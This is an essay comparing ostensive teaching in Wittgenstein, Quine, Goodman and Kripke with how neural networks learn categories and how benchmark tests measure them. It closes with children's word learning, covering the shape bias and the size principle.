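# Do Models That Pass Concept Tests Grasp the Concept? Ostensive Teaching and Generalisation in Neural Networks

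## Teaching a word by pointing, and testing a model on it

Ostensive definition means explaining a word by pointing to things it applies to. Parents teach children the names of colours and animals this way, and travellers without a common language use it to teach each other nouns. After a few examples, the learner can usually apply the word to things nobody has pointed at. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognisers and chatbots, also learn from examples, though from far more of them. Their developers usually test them on further examples of the same kind, and people often take a high score as proof that the network has grasped the concept. To judge whether it is, we need to know what pointing does for a human learner and what the test measures in a network.

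### Three kinds of definition

An intensional definition states the condition a thing must meet. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. An extensional definition lists everything the word covers. Hitchcock's guide to defining terms, *Definition*, gives the example "a corvid is a crow or raven or jackdaw or jay or magpie". The corvid family has 120 species, so such a list can easily miss some.

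In an ostensive definition, a teacher points to a few examples of a word and the learner infers what else it covers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, answers the question "What is red?" by pointing to a stop sign, a shirt, a traffic light, some blood and a business card, and adds that a strict teacher would also point to the sky and say "No". Yudkowsky called this an extensional definition. A reader later rightly corrected the label, because an extensional definition is the complete list and nobody can point to every red thing. The learner has to generalise from the examples and may infer the wrong rule, like the pupil in Wittgenstein who sees two nuts, hears "two" and takes it for the name of that group of nuts.

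To lower the risk, Hitchcock recommends pointing to objects that differ in every respect except the intended one, or that match in every respect but one, such as a yellow crayon and an otherwise identical green one. But Hitchcock warns that an understanding gained by ostension is limited to the sphere in which the pupil gained it, and that a child may extend it wrongly, for example by calling a whale a fish.

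Bertrand Russell thought that every chain of verbal definitions must end in words that people learn by ostension, or pointing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) finds that nothing in the logic of ostensive definition supports treating it as the foundation of language, and credits Ludwig Wittgenstein with the decisive criticism.

### The builders and the slab

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) begins with a childhood memory from Augustine's *Confessions*, in which his elders named an object and moved towards it, and he grasped that the sound was its name. Wittgenstein draws from this a general picture of language: words name objects, sentences combine names, and the meaning of a word is the object it stands for. He objects in §1 that anyone who thinks this way has in mind words like "table", "bread" and people's names, and assumes that other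 kinds of word need no separate explanation. In his counterexample, someone hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" in a table and finds a colour sample beside it, then recites the numbers up to five, taking out one apple of the sample's colour at each number. The shopkeeper does something different with each word, and none of these steps involves an object that "five" names.

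In §2, Wittgenstein imagines a language that Augustine's picture does fit. It has only four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam", which a builder, A, uses to get building stones from an assistant, B. A calls out a word, and B brings the stone that B has learnt to bring at that call. In §6, Wittgenstein imagines that this is the entire language of a tribe. The adults bring up their children to do this work, to use these words as they do it, and to react in this way when others use them. As part of this upbringing, a teacher points to a slab to direct the child's attention to it and says "slab".

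Wittgenstein calls this ostensive teaching rather than ostensive definition, because the child cannot yet ask what the thing's name is. The two are easy to confuse because the teacher makes the same gesture in both. But people need training to ask for a name (§27), and the builders' language has no way to do it. Someone who holds up a chess piece and says "This is the king" tells the hearer how to use it only if the hearer already knows the game, or at least knows what a piece in a game is (§31). The builders' child has no such background knowledge to give the name a place. McBride (1972), in *The Later Wittgenstein's Conception of Teaching*, concludes that a pupil can misread the gesture in either case, but can misread a definition only where a definition is possible.

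On this account, Augustine's mistake was to describe the infant as a foreigner in a strange country who already has a language, only not this one (§32). In *Augustinian BabyLM*, the linguist Bylinina (2026) regards the dispute as open, because researchers credit newborns with systems for objects, number, agents and space before they have any words.

Wittgenstein grants that pointing may set up an association between word and thing, so that perhaps a picture of a slab comes to the child's mind at the sound. But the purpose of the builders' words is not to evoke pictures. The child shows an understanding of "Slab!" by acting on it, and the pointing helped to bring this about "only together with a particular training". With different training, Wittgenstein writes, the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding. A second tribe might point to the same slabs and utter the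 same word, but train its children to stand clear of the stone at the call. Those children would make the same association but understand the word differently. Wittgenstein compares this to a brake lever, which is not even a lever apart from the rest of the mechanism.

How much "training" covers here is unclear. McBride notes that the English translation uses the word for both *Abrichtung*, which Germans ordinarily reserve for animals, and the broader *Unterricht* (instruction). McBride takes the "particular training" to be an induction into the rest of the culture, into everything that makes sense of giving and obeying an order. That reading fits the brake lever, but the argument doesn't require it, because changing the drill alone would change what the child understands by the word, even if the culture stayed the same.

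### How a network learns a category, and what the test measures

A classifier is a network that sorts items into categories. To build one that names the colours of paint samples, people first label several thousand photographs of samples "red", "blue", "green" and so on. The program turns each photograph into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the results through further layers of similar arithmetic until the last layer produces a score for every colour word. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. A formula compares the scores with the human label and returns a single number, the error, which is large when the right word scored low. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds through the photographs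 the error is small, although no one has given the program a rule for "red".

Low error on the training photographs proves little, because the weights may fit quirks of those particular photographs. Developers therefore hold back some labelled photographs. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) distinguishes three sets. Developers use training data to set the weights, validation data to make choices such as the network's design and when to stop training, and test data only once the procedure is final. A set that someone has used to decide when to stop training no longer counts as a test set, even if it is still called one.

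Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what the score estimates. The test yields the average error over the n held-back items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to item i, yᵢ is the human label, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Sixty mistakes on 1,000 paint samples make 6 per cent. Developers want to know the expected error,

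R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which is the average over the whole population that supplied the items. The first number is a good estimate of the second if the test items played no part in making the model, if they are independent random draws from that one population, and if there are enough of them. *Model validation in machine learning* has a case that fails on numbers. With 18 test items, only one of them a positive, a model can get 17 right and score 94.4 per cent, while nobody learns much about whether it can detect a positive.

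This reasoning applies only to the population that supplied the items. The training distribution is the population behind the training data, with all its typical features and correlations. If every paint sample lay under the same lamp, that lighting is part of the training distribution. An in-distribution test uses items that are new to the model but come from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution items differ from it systematically, for example in style, background, combination or context. The whale is an out-of-distribution item for Hitchcock's child.

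Very small differences between test sets can affect a model's score. ImageNet is a collection of labelled web photographs on which image recognition improved sharply in 2012. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new version by imitating the original collection method. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it, though their ranking held. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two teams gathered pictures, rather than to old scores inflated by years of tuning to the original test, because the gap was narrower for the more recent and more accurate models.

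A score can also overstate a model's ability on the original test. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is a right answer for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a benchmark score to general skill at image classification as a separate inference, which needs evidence from other datasets and an argument that the benchmark captures the task.

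The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a comparable distinction between definitions that have no actual counterexamples and those that have no possible ones. A perfect held-out score meets a weaker standard than either, because it means only that one sample from one population contained no counterexample.

### Where the two procedures differ

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes learning from labelled examples as "an ostensive approach par excellence", since people show the machine a series of objects and name each one. It can also go wrong in the same way as ostensive teaching. Demichelis recalls a classifier that equated snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Snow was what Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls a distinction, a feature that separates members from non-members in one environment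 without defining the category. Still, the classifier's situation differs from that of the builders' child, and not always to the classifier's disadvantage.

A classifier's training data includes labelled examples of what a word does not apply to. Every sample labelled "blue" is also an example of something that is not red, and the error rises if the classifier gives "red" a high score on it. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) discusses a method that gives each word its own classifier, usually trained both on things people call by that word and on things they do not. The paper considers this a good fit with theories of human concept learning. The pointing in §6 includes no such negative examples, although a child who brings a beam by mistake will presumably be corrected. In a note to §30, Wittgenstein doubts whether pointing to something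 that is *not* red should still count as a definition of "red", even if it has the same effect on the learner.

The classifier takes no part in the building. When B fetches a stone, A either continues with the wall or sends B back. Training only gives the classifier a label, adjusts its weights, and moves on to the next photograph. In §7 Wittgenstein describes a similar exercise, in which the teacher points to a stone and the pupil says its name. He is willing to call this a language-game too, but it is part of the instruction. In the practice that the instruction serves, one person calls out words and the other acts on them. The paint classifier only names what it is shown, as the pupil does in the exercise, whereas B has to bring the stone that A names.

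Some networks are trained with rewards instead of labels. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that develop signals for a shared task through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success. The paper argues that the reward gives the agents a practice in which signals can be used correctly or incorrectly, and that they learn to signal in regular, coordinated ways without starting from any words. This answers the complaint about missing activity, but it leaves open whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in accord with one, which Wittgenstein treats as a further question.

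Nobody labels anything in the basic training of a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, because the text supplies the answers. The training program hides a word, or stops before the next one, and the network scores every word that could go there. The error is large if the actual word scored low, and the program adjusts the weights as it does for a classifier. The model therefore learns "red" from the words that appear near it, such as "wine", "traffic light" and "debt", without being shown anything red. Developers then train chatbots further on sample conversations and ratings of answers.

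Molino and Tagliabue (2023), in *Witgenstein's influence on artificial intelligence*, trace a line from Wittgenstein towards this approach through Margaret Masterman, who attended his 1933–34 course and later did machine translation work based on the idea that words get their meaning from use. However, a text-only model learns only from written use, so its training data contains many reports of people fetching slabs but not the fetching itself.

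Bylinina tested what a small amount of pointing would add to learning from text. In a small language model, each word normally starts as a random list of numbers. For words that label regions of photographs, Bylinina instead used the average of the visual features of all the regions they label, and then trained the model on about ten million words of text alone. Over nine configurations, accuracy on a benchmark of object properties rose by 1.3 points on average, while the main grammar benchmark showed no consistent change. Bylinina also built a test from pairs such as "a cucumber is green" and "a dune is green". In three runs, the model given visual features scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher on this test than the one with random starting values, with the largest gain for colour.

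The gain is real but small, and Bylinina could not trace it to the seeded words. The seeded words are also the frequent ones, and after correcting for frequency, pairs with and without seeded nouns improved by about the same amount. In the terms of §6, the experiment adds an association between word and thing but doesn't change the rest of the training.

### The word "red"

Suppose the paint classifier correctly names 99 per cent of new samples, all from the same makers' cards and under the same lamp. An English speaker who can do that can usually also recognise burgundy as a dark red and understand that a company "in the red" has losses or debts. The speaker says that someone with orange-brown hair has red hair, but would return a tin of "red" paint in that colour. Some of this usage is local custom. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that Hungarian puts the colour of stop signs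 and the colour of blood in different categories, which would split Yudkowsky's set of samples.

A test on more paint cards contains none of these cases. The classifier would score 99 per cent whether it could handle dark shades and hair or had tied "red" to a feature that red cards share only under that lamp. A language model may have different gaps. It may have learned from text to explain "in the red" and define burgundy faultlessly, but that doesn't show how it would handle a paint sample, or a sentence that uses "red" in a way its training text rarely did. For both kinds of network, the question is whether success on the tested cases gives good reason to expect success on the others, and how much of that wider success is needed before we can say that the network has the concept.

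## Why examples do not settle a meaning by themselves

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule for continuing them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and they have drawn two conclusions from it that are easily confused. The epistemic conclusion is that the teacher means something definite, but the learner cannot tell from the examples what it is. The constitutive conclusion is that there is no fact about what the teacher means. Writers often cite Wittgenstein, W. V. O. Quine, Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke together, although their arguments support different conclusions and need different replies.

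### Two nuts and five red samples

In §28 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers defining "two" by pointing to two nuts. He calls the definition perfectly exact, although a hearer who does not know what kind of word "two" is may take it for the name of the group. Conversely, if someone wants to name the group, the hearer may take the name for a numeral. The nuts have a number, a colour and a shape, and the teacher makes the same gesture whichever of these the word is for, so a hearer who has only the gesture and the word can take the word in several ways. In the earlier *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein gives the example of pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". As Demichelis recounts, "tove" could then mean pencil, round, wood, one or hard.

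A teacher can specify what kind of thing the word names by saying "This number is called 'two'". Wittgenstein agrees that this sometimes prevents a misunderstanding (§29), but it helps only a hearer who understands "number", which itself needs explaining. A hearer could also follow the teacher's attention, watching the teacher's eyes trace the outline of a circle and even feeling what the teacher feels, and still use "circle" for something else (§34). The learner's use of the word shows how they understood the definition.

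This is an epistemic argument. The teacher means the number two, and the hearer may get it right or wrong.

Several examples of a word can still leave many possible meanings open. Suppose a teacher explains "red" with a cherry, a snooker ball, a glass bead, a polished apple and a Christmas bauble, all of which are red, round and shiny. If the learner attends only to those three features, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of object. A rule for the word either includes or excludes each type, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Because the five samples all belong to one type, they eliminate only the 128 rules that exclude it, and the first sample alone would have eliminated all of those. The other 128 rules fit every sample but differ on other types of object. For example, only 64 of them include a dull red brick.

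| Rule for "red" | Fits the five samples | Covers a dull red brick | Covers a shiny green marble |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes | yes | no |
| round | yes | no | yes |
| shiny | yes | no | yes |
| red and round | yes | no | no |
| red or round | yes | yes | yes |

If the teacher now calls the brick "red" and the marble "not red", 32 rules remain. One of them is "red, unless it is round and dull", and a learner who adopts it will seem to understand the word until asked about a red rubber ball. Labelling all eight types would leave only one rule, but each added feature doubles the number of types, so ten features give 1,024.

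A test can fail to rule out any of the rules that fit the training examples. Suppose developers train a classifier on red, round, shiny things labelled "red" and grey, square, dull things labelled "not red", then test it on held-back examples of the same two kinds. Of the 256 rules, 64 get every test item right, including all five in the table. The developers cannot tell from a score of 100 per cent which of the 64 the classifier has learned.

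### The rabbit and the snow

Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language has never been translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists some things the word could refer to: rabbits, animals, white things, that particular rabbit, or "undetached parts of rabbits". The linguist can check several of these. If the speaker refuses to call a white hen "gavagai", the word means neither "animal" nor "white thing".

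Undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages, the brief temporal slices that make up a rabbit's life, are harder to exclude. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so a speaker would agree to "gavagai" in exactly the same situations on all three readings, and more pointing would not help the linguist choose between them. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as a moment ago would help, but only once the linguist has translated "the same", and Quine argued that the linguist can keep a rival reading of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of such words.

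So far the argument shows only that the linguist's evidence does not decide between the translations. To reach the constitutive conclusion, that nothing makes "gavagai" refer to rabbits rather than their parts, Quine needs the further premise that nothing fixes what speakers refer to except what they are disposed to say in which situations. Many philosophers reject this premise. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how such behaviourist programmes gave way to others like David Lewis's, which starts from all the physical facts about a person and works out what the person believes and wants. The paper proposes a similar approach to neural networks, starting from their structure, weights, activations and history. Researchers can inspect all of these, so they are better placed than Quine's linguist, though it is hard to see which activation would favour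 rabbits over undetached rabbit parts.

*Concept Alignment* (2024) uses the argument to ask whether the words in ChatGPT's English mean what they mean when friends talk to each other. It reads Quine as challenging the idea that taking part in a language-game is enough to give someone the concepts the other party intends. If that is right, though, we can also doubt whether the friends mean the same things by their words.

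Demichelis argues that the classifier that had seen wolves only in snow was in the linguist's position, so nobody should be surprised if its word "wolf" designates snow. He describes the classifier's evidence fairly, but snow is a rival to "wolf" in the way that "white thing" is a rival to "rabbit", and a photograph of a wolf on grass would separate the two. The case illustrates the epistemic problem, which better examples can reduce, but does not support Quine's stronger thesis about the readings that no example can separate.

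Demichelis also concludes that looking for the rule behind a network's labels makes no sense, because the use of words does not rest on rules that anyone could state. This seems too pessimistic, since his own article describes LIME, a program that estimates which pixels of a picture led a classifier to its answer. Someone who learns that a classifier labelled a picture "wolf" because of its snowy pixels does not know the whole rule, but can predict that the classifier may fail to recognise wolves on grass.

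One may object that children never consider meanings like "undetached rabbit parts". *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) develops this objection into a theory. It concedes that learners who compare the situations in which they hear a word cannot separate two meanings that always occur together. But Quine thought that people find some meanings more plausible than others. The paper shows that such a ranking makes words learnable even with infinitely many candidates, and calculates how weak the ranking can be. This is a good reply to the epistemic argument, provided that teacher and learner rank the candidates alike, but nothing guarantees that a classifier ranks wolves above snow.

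### Green and grue

Goodman's 1955 example concerns prediction rather than teaching. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is green and, since 2030 has not arrived, also grue. The observations therefore support "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally. But as *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) points out, the two hypotheses differ over the next emerald found after the date has passed, which should be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. Neither hypothesis requires any emerald to change colour. In the terms used for the red samples, the date of observation is one more feature, which nobody can vary before 2030.

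David Hume argued that past regularities cannot justify any prediction about the future. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that Goodman accepts this and asks why we treat "All emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture but not "All emeralds are grue". Goodman calls a predicate "projectible" if we may extend it to new cases. The riddle shows that the evidence alone does not make "green" projectible and "grue" not. It does not put the meaning of "green" in doubt. But a learner who has only seen samples before 2030 also faces a problem about meaning, since "green" might be the teacher's word for grue.

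Most people first reply that "green" is simpler, because the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the language one starts from. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", and would think that definition contrived. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should not be surprised to make wrong predictions. That is true, but before 2030 both peoples make the same correct predictions about emeralds, so the evidence does not yet show whose concepts fit the world better.

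Machine learning also relies on a preference for simple hypotheses, and *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* warns that this preference can admit a trend that is simple to express but nonsensical. Its other example is a hiring program that learns from twenty years of résumés at a workplace biased against women. The pattern in those records is real, but the records do not show whether anyone should project it.

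Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched, meaning that we have long used it to classify and predict. Quine added that evolution had shaped these habits, since noticing green things benefited our ancestors. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what follows if networks have other habits. The question comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a well-known example, a change that no human can see makes a network label a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Buckner reports a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on adversarial images went on to classify new, ordinary photographs well. The networks were apparently using features that humans cannot perceive but that do help to predict the label, although researchers had first thought such errors came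 from learning noise.

Such features are as foreign to human classification as "grue" is, yet they are projectible, at least within ordinary photographs. Buckner leaves open whether they belong to the things in the pictures or are artefacts of the method, comparable to lens flare. Either way, the objection that no actual learner would consider bizarre rules needs qualifying, because a network may well adopt a rule that no human would think of and do well on the test with it.

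### The pupil who adds two, and Kripke's quus

Wittgenstein returns to the problem in §185 with a pupil who has learned to write out number series. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes the expected numbers up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that this is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein compares the pupil to a person who naturally looks from the fingertip towards the wrist when someone points.

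The teacher cannot settle the disagreement by saying "I meant you to write 1002 after 1000," because the teacher cannot have thought of every step in advance, including the one from 100,034 to 100,036 (§§186–187). Saying that the pupil was to write the next number but one every time doesn't help either, because they disagree about what follows from that sentence at each point. The problem therefore applies to the teacher as well as the pupil, since we still have to explain what made it true that the teacher meant 1002.

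Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops this into a sceptical argument. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic says that the answer should have been 5. By "plus", the sceptic suggests, this person has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

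All the person's past answers agree with quus as well as with addition. The sceptic is not disputing the arithmetic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, 125 certainly is the sum of 68 and 57, and the dispute is about whether "plus" was this person's word for the sum. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, there must be some fact that makes it false, and he argues that there is none:

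1. If the person meant addition by "plus", some fact about the person makes this so.
2. That fact must exclude quus and all similar functions, and it must show why 125 is the answer the person ought to give.
3. The person's past answers do not exclude quus.
4. Neither do the person's instructions, mental images or dispositions, nor any other fact on offer.
5. So there is no fact that the person meant addition. The argument does not depend on the word "plus" or on the past tense, so there is no fact about what anybody means by any word.

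Kripke spends most of his effort on step 4 and works through about ten candidates. One is that the person learned to add by counting out one heap of marbles, then another, and then counting them all together. The sceptic replies that by "count" the person may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting only in the cases that have come up so far. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction that explains "count" in the same way.

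The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. If they still cannot find the fact that singles out addition, ignorance is not the reason. This is why most commentators read the argument as constitutive, although Hannah Ginsborg defends an epistemological reading. The problem is more serious than the one with the red samples, where the learner needed more examples, because even a complete record of the person's life would not be enough.

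Kripke called the conclusion "insane and intolerable". In the solution he attributed to Wittgenstein, we stop looking for such a fact and rely on a community's agreement about who is adding correctly.

### Would say and should say

The most popular reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, the reply goes, someone who means addition by "plus" is disposed to give the sum, even for numbers they have never added. This rules out quus in its original form, because the person would have answered 125.

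Kripke has three objections to the dispositional theory. First, people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that nobody could take them in before dying, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything a person is disposed to say. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and the dispositional theory implies that this person is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. Third, a disposition concerns what people would answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" determines what they should answer.

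Simon Blackburn replies to the first objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that the glass has endless dispositions too. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian finds the comparison unfair. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the very long numbers. With such a brain the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks that this gives them the potential to be world champion.

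Jared Warren concentrates on mistakes. He holds that people mean addition if, when sober, rested and otherwise undisturbed, they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and their proportion of wrong answers tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. This deals well with drunkenness and slips. One objection, raised in the encyclopedia, is that someone who meant a quus-like function and reliably got it wrong would have the same disposition. The objection is hard to refute, but it requires a person who errs at every opportunity without any sign of it, and one may think that a theory of meaning can accept that. The approach still has defenders, including Schlosser (2010), whose *The metaphysics of rule-following* proposes a causal version of it for reasoning and intentional action.

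Lewis tried to exclude quus directly by arguing that instances of adding resemble one another in a way that instances of quadding do not, so addition is the more eligible meaning. This applies the complaint about bizarre rules to what fixes meaning, rather than to what learners happen to consider. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean by "plus" without first working out which function is the most natural.

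### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Kripke builds on a paradox that Wittgenstein states in §201 and, in the same section, calls a misunderstanding. The paradox is that a rule cannot settle what anyone is to do, because anything a person does fits the rule under some interpretation. Wittgenstein points out that we give one interpretation after another, each satisfying us only until we think of the next. For him this shows "that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". We show this grasp in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. An interpretation only replaces one expression of the rule with another. Someone who has learned to react to a signpost in a certain way, within a custom of using signposts, usually follows it without interpreting it (§198).

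John McDowell concludes that Kripke accepted a paradox that Wittgenstein had dissolved. The sceptic can ask about "quount" only if understanding "count" always means having something else in mind that itself needs interpreting, and McDowell rejects that assumption. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker call the sceptic's conclusion "conceptual nihilism" and point out that it refutes itself, because if it were true, the words used to state it would mean nothing.

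These replies stop the regress of interpretations, but they are less successful at explaining what makes 1002 right and 1004 wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one can ask for that explanation without assuming that anything in the mind gives instructions. The pupil in §185 writes 1004 as readily as others write 1002, and neither the pupil nor the others interpret the order. The difference must therefore lie elsewhere, and for Wittgenstein it lies in the custom.

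A neural network also goes from input to output without relying on an interpretation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that this does not make it a rule-follower. According to the paper, a machine can produce sequences that match addition, but following the rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

### The sceptic and the language model

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. However well a model does on held-back items, or on any finite set of out-of-distribution items, its answers also fit some other rule that diverges from the intended one on untested items. They also reject the dispositional reply, because training gives a model a disposition to produce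 certain words in certain contexts, but nothing about that disposition shows that it is for plus rather than quus.

The argument is a sound epistemic warning to people who design tests. Its constitutive version is a poor reason to distinguish models from people, because human schooling is finite too. If no fact makes it true that a person is adding, the lack of such a fact is not a defect peculiar to the model. Barman and colleagues see one asymmetry, which is that a speaker is continually open to correction by other speakers, whereas a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases. Blackburn's objection to Kripke also applies here, because a community's dispositions are as finite as an individual's.

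Their experiments show how little a right answer can reveal about the rule behind it. They gave ten open models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every intermediate state. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but executed the procedure correctly for only 24 of those 90. On 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right. The models tested are older and weaker than the best current ones, so these scores don't show what the best models can do.

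Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem predicts a related result, that models' accuracy at addition collapses beyond the lengths they trained on. But Kripke's argument doesn't predict any errors. His sceptic raises the doubt about a person whose every answer so far has been correct, and would raise it about a flawless model. The collapse is evidence for the more ordinary hypothesis that these models had learned something other than the general rule. The researchers could find that out because they asked for sums on which the general rule and what the models had learned give different answers.

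## What lets a human learner go on correctly from examples

Children learn words from a few examples and then use them much as their parents do, even though the examples also fit countless other rules. Something must guide children towards the intended rule. Some philosophers and psychologists look for this guidance in the learner, others in the world, the speaker, or the community that uses the word. Neural networks have some of these aids, lack others, and acquire a few in a different way.

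### A place prepared for the word

Wittgenstein thinks pointing works for learners who already speak because they know what the new word is for. "That is called 'sepia'" explains the word to someone who knows it is a colour word (§30). Likewise, even someone who picked up chess only by watching can learn from "This is the king", because "the place for it was already prepared" (§31).

In §33 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines an objector who says that the learner needs no language, only a correct guess about whether the teacher is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. Wittgenstein responds by asking what pointing to the colour consists of. People attend to the blue of a vase in many ways, for instance by covering its outline with a hand or by trying to remember where they saw that blue before. Whether any of these acts counts as attending to the colour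 depends on the circumstances, so guessing what the teacher is pointing to is not simple.

This account explains how people learn a second colour word better than it explains how they learn their first. Children learning their first words cannot already know what kind of thing each word refers to, unless some of that knowledge is inborn.

Developers build a prepared place of a sort into a classifier. The paint classifier can only score colour words, so it cannot take "red" for a number or for the name of a group of cards. But only the developers know that the outputs stand for colours, and the network may still tie "red" to the gloss on the cards. A language model gets its places from text, where "red" appears in many of the same positions as "blue" and "green".

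### Inborn similarity and the shape bias

Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" starts with what a learner finds similar before learning any words. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. In a passage that *Natural kind* quotes, Quine argues that without "some such prior spacing of qualities" nobody could acquire a habit, since all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different.

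He attributed this sense of similarity to evolution, but in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he writes that people's standards of similarity change as they mature and that science eventually replaces them with standards based on theory. Hitchcock's child who calls a whale a fish is probably following the inborn standard and has to learn to override it.

A general sense of similarity does not tell a learner which similarity matters for a particular word. A red circle resembles a red triangle in colour and a blue circle in shape. Young children mostly go by shape when they learn names for objects, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. Landau, Smith and Jones showed in 1988 that two- and three-year-olds extend a new noun to objects of the same shape rather than the same size or texture.

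The shape bias is at least partly learned. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, describes a 2002 study in which Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for categories whose members shared a shape. The children learned those names, and then began to use shape to name entirely new objects too.

Image networks can acquire a similar preference. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on ImageNet tended to match new objects to a single example by shape rather than colour. The strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, even though they classified photographs about equally well.

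### Three Dalmatians and the size principle

Shape does not settle how wide a word is, because a Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2007 that learners draw a conclusion from the choice of examples. Suppose that a teacher picks examples at random from the things a word covers. If the word covers N objects, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/N, and the chance of picking a particular sequence of n is (1/N)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h about the word's meaning is then

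P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/N)ⁿ,

where P(h) is how likely the learner thought h beforehand. Hypotheses that do not fit the examples drop out. Among those that fit, narrower ones gain, and they gain more with every example. This is the size principle.

Suppose "Dalmatian" covers 10 objects, "dog" 100 and "animal" 1,000. Seeing one Dalmatian as an example of the word supports the three meanings in the ratio 1/10 to 1/100 to 1/1,000, or 100 : 10 : 1. Seeing three Dalmatians supports them in the ratio 1,000,000 : 1,000 : 1. But children find categories such as dogs more natural than wider ones such as animals, so the lower half of the table shows the results for a learner who initially thinks "dog" twenty times as likely as either of the other meanings.

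| | Dalmatian | dog | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| after one Dalmatian | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| after three Dalmatians | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Start favouring "dog" | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| after one Dalmatian | 33.2% | 66.4% | 0.3% |
| after three Dalmatians | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0001% |

With the second starting point, "dog" is still ahead by two to one after one Dalmatian, but "Dalmatian" leads by fifty to one after three. If the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for the teacher to pick three Dalmatians in a row. Xu and Tenenbaum found this pattern in adults and in three- and four-year-olds. Without needing an example of what the word excludes, these learners often extended a new word to other dogs after one Dalmatian but mostly kept it to Dalmatians after three.

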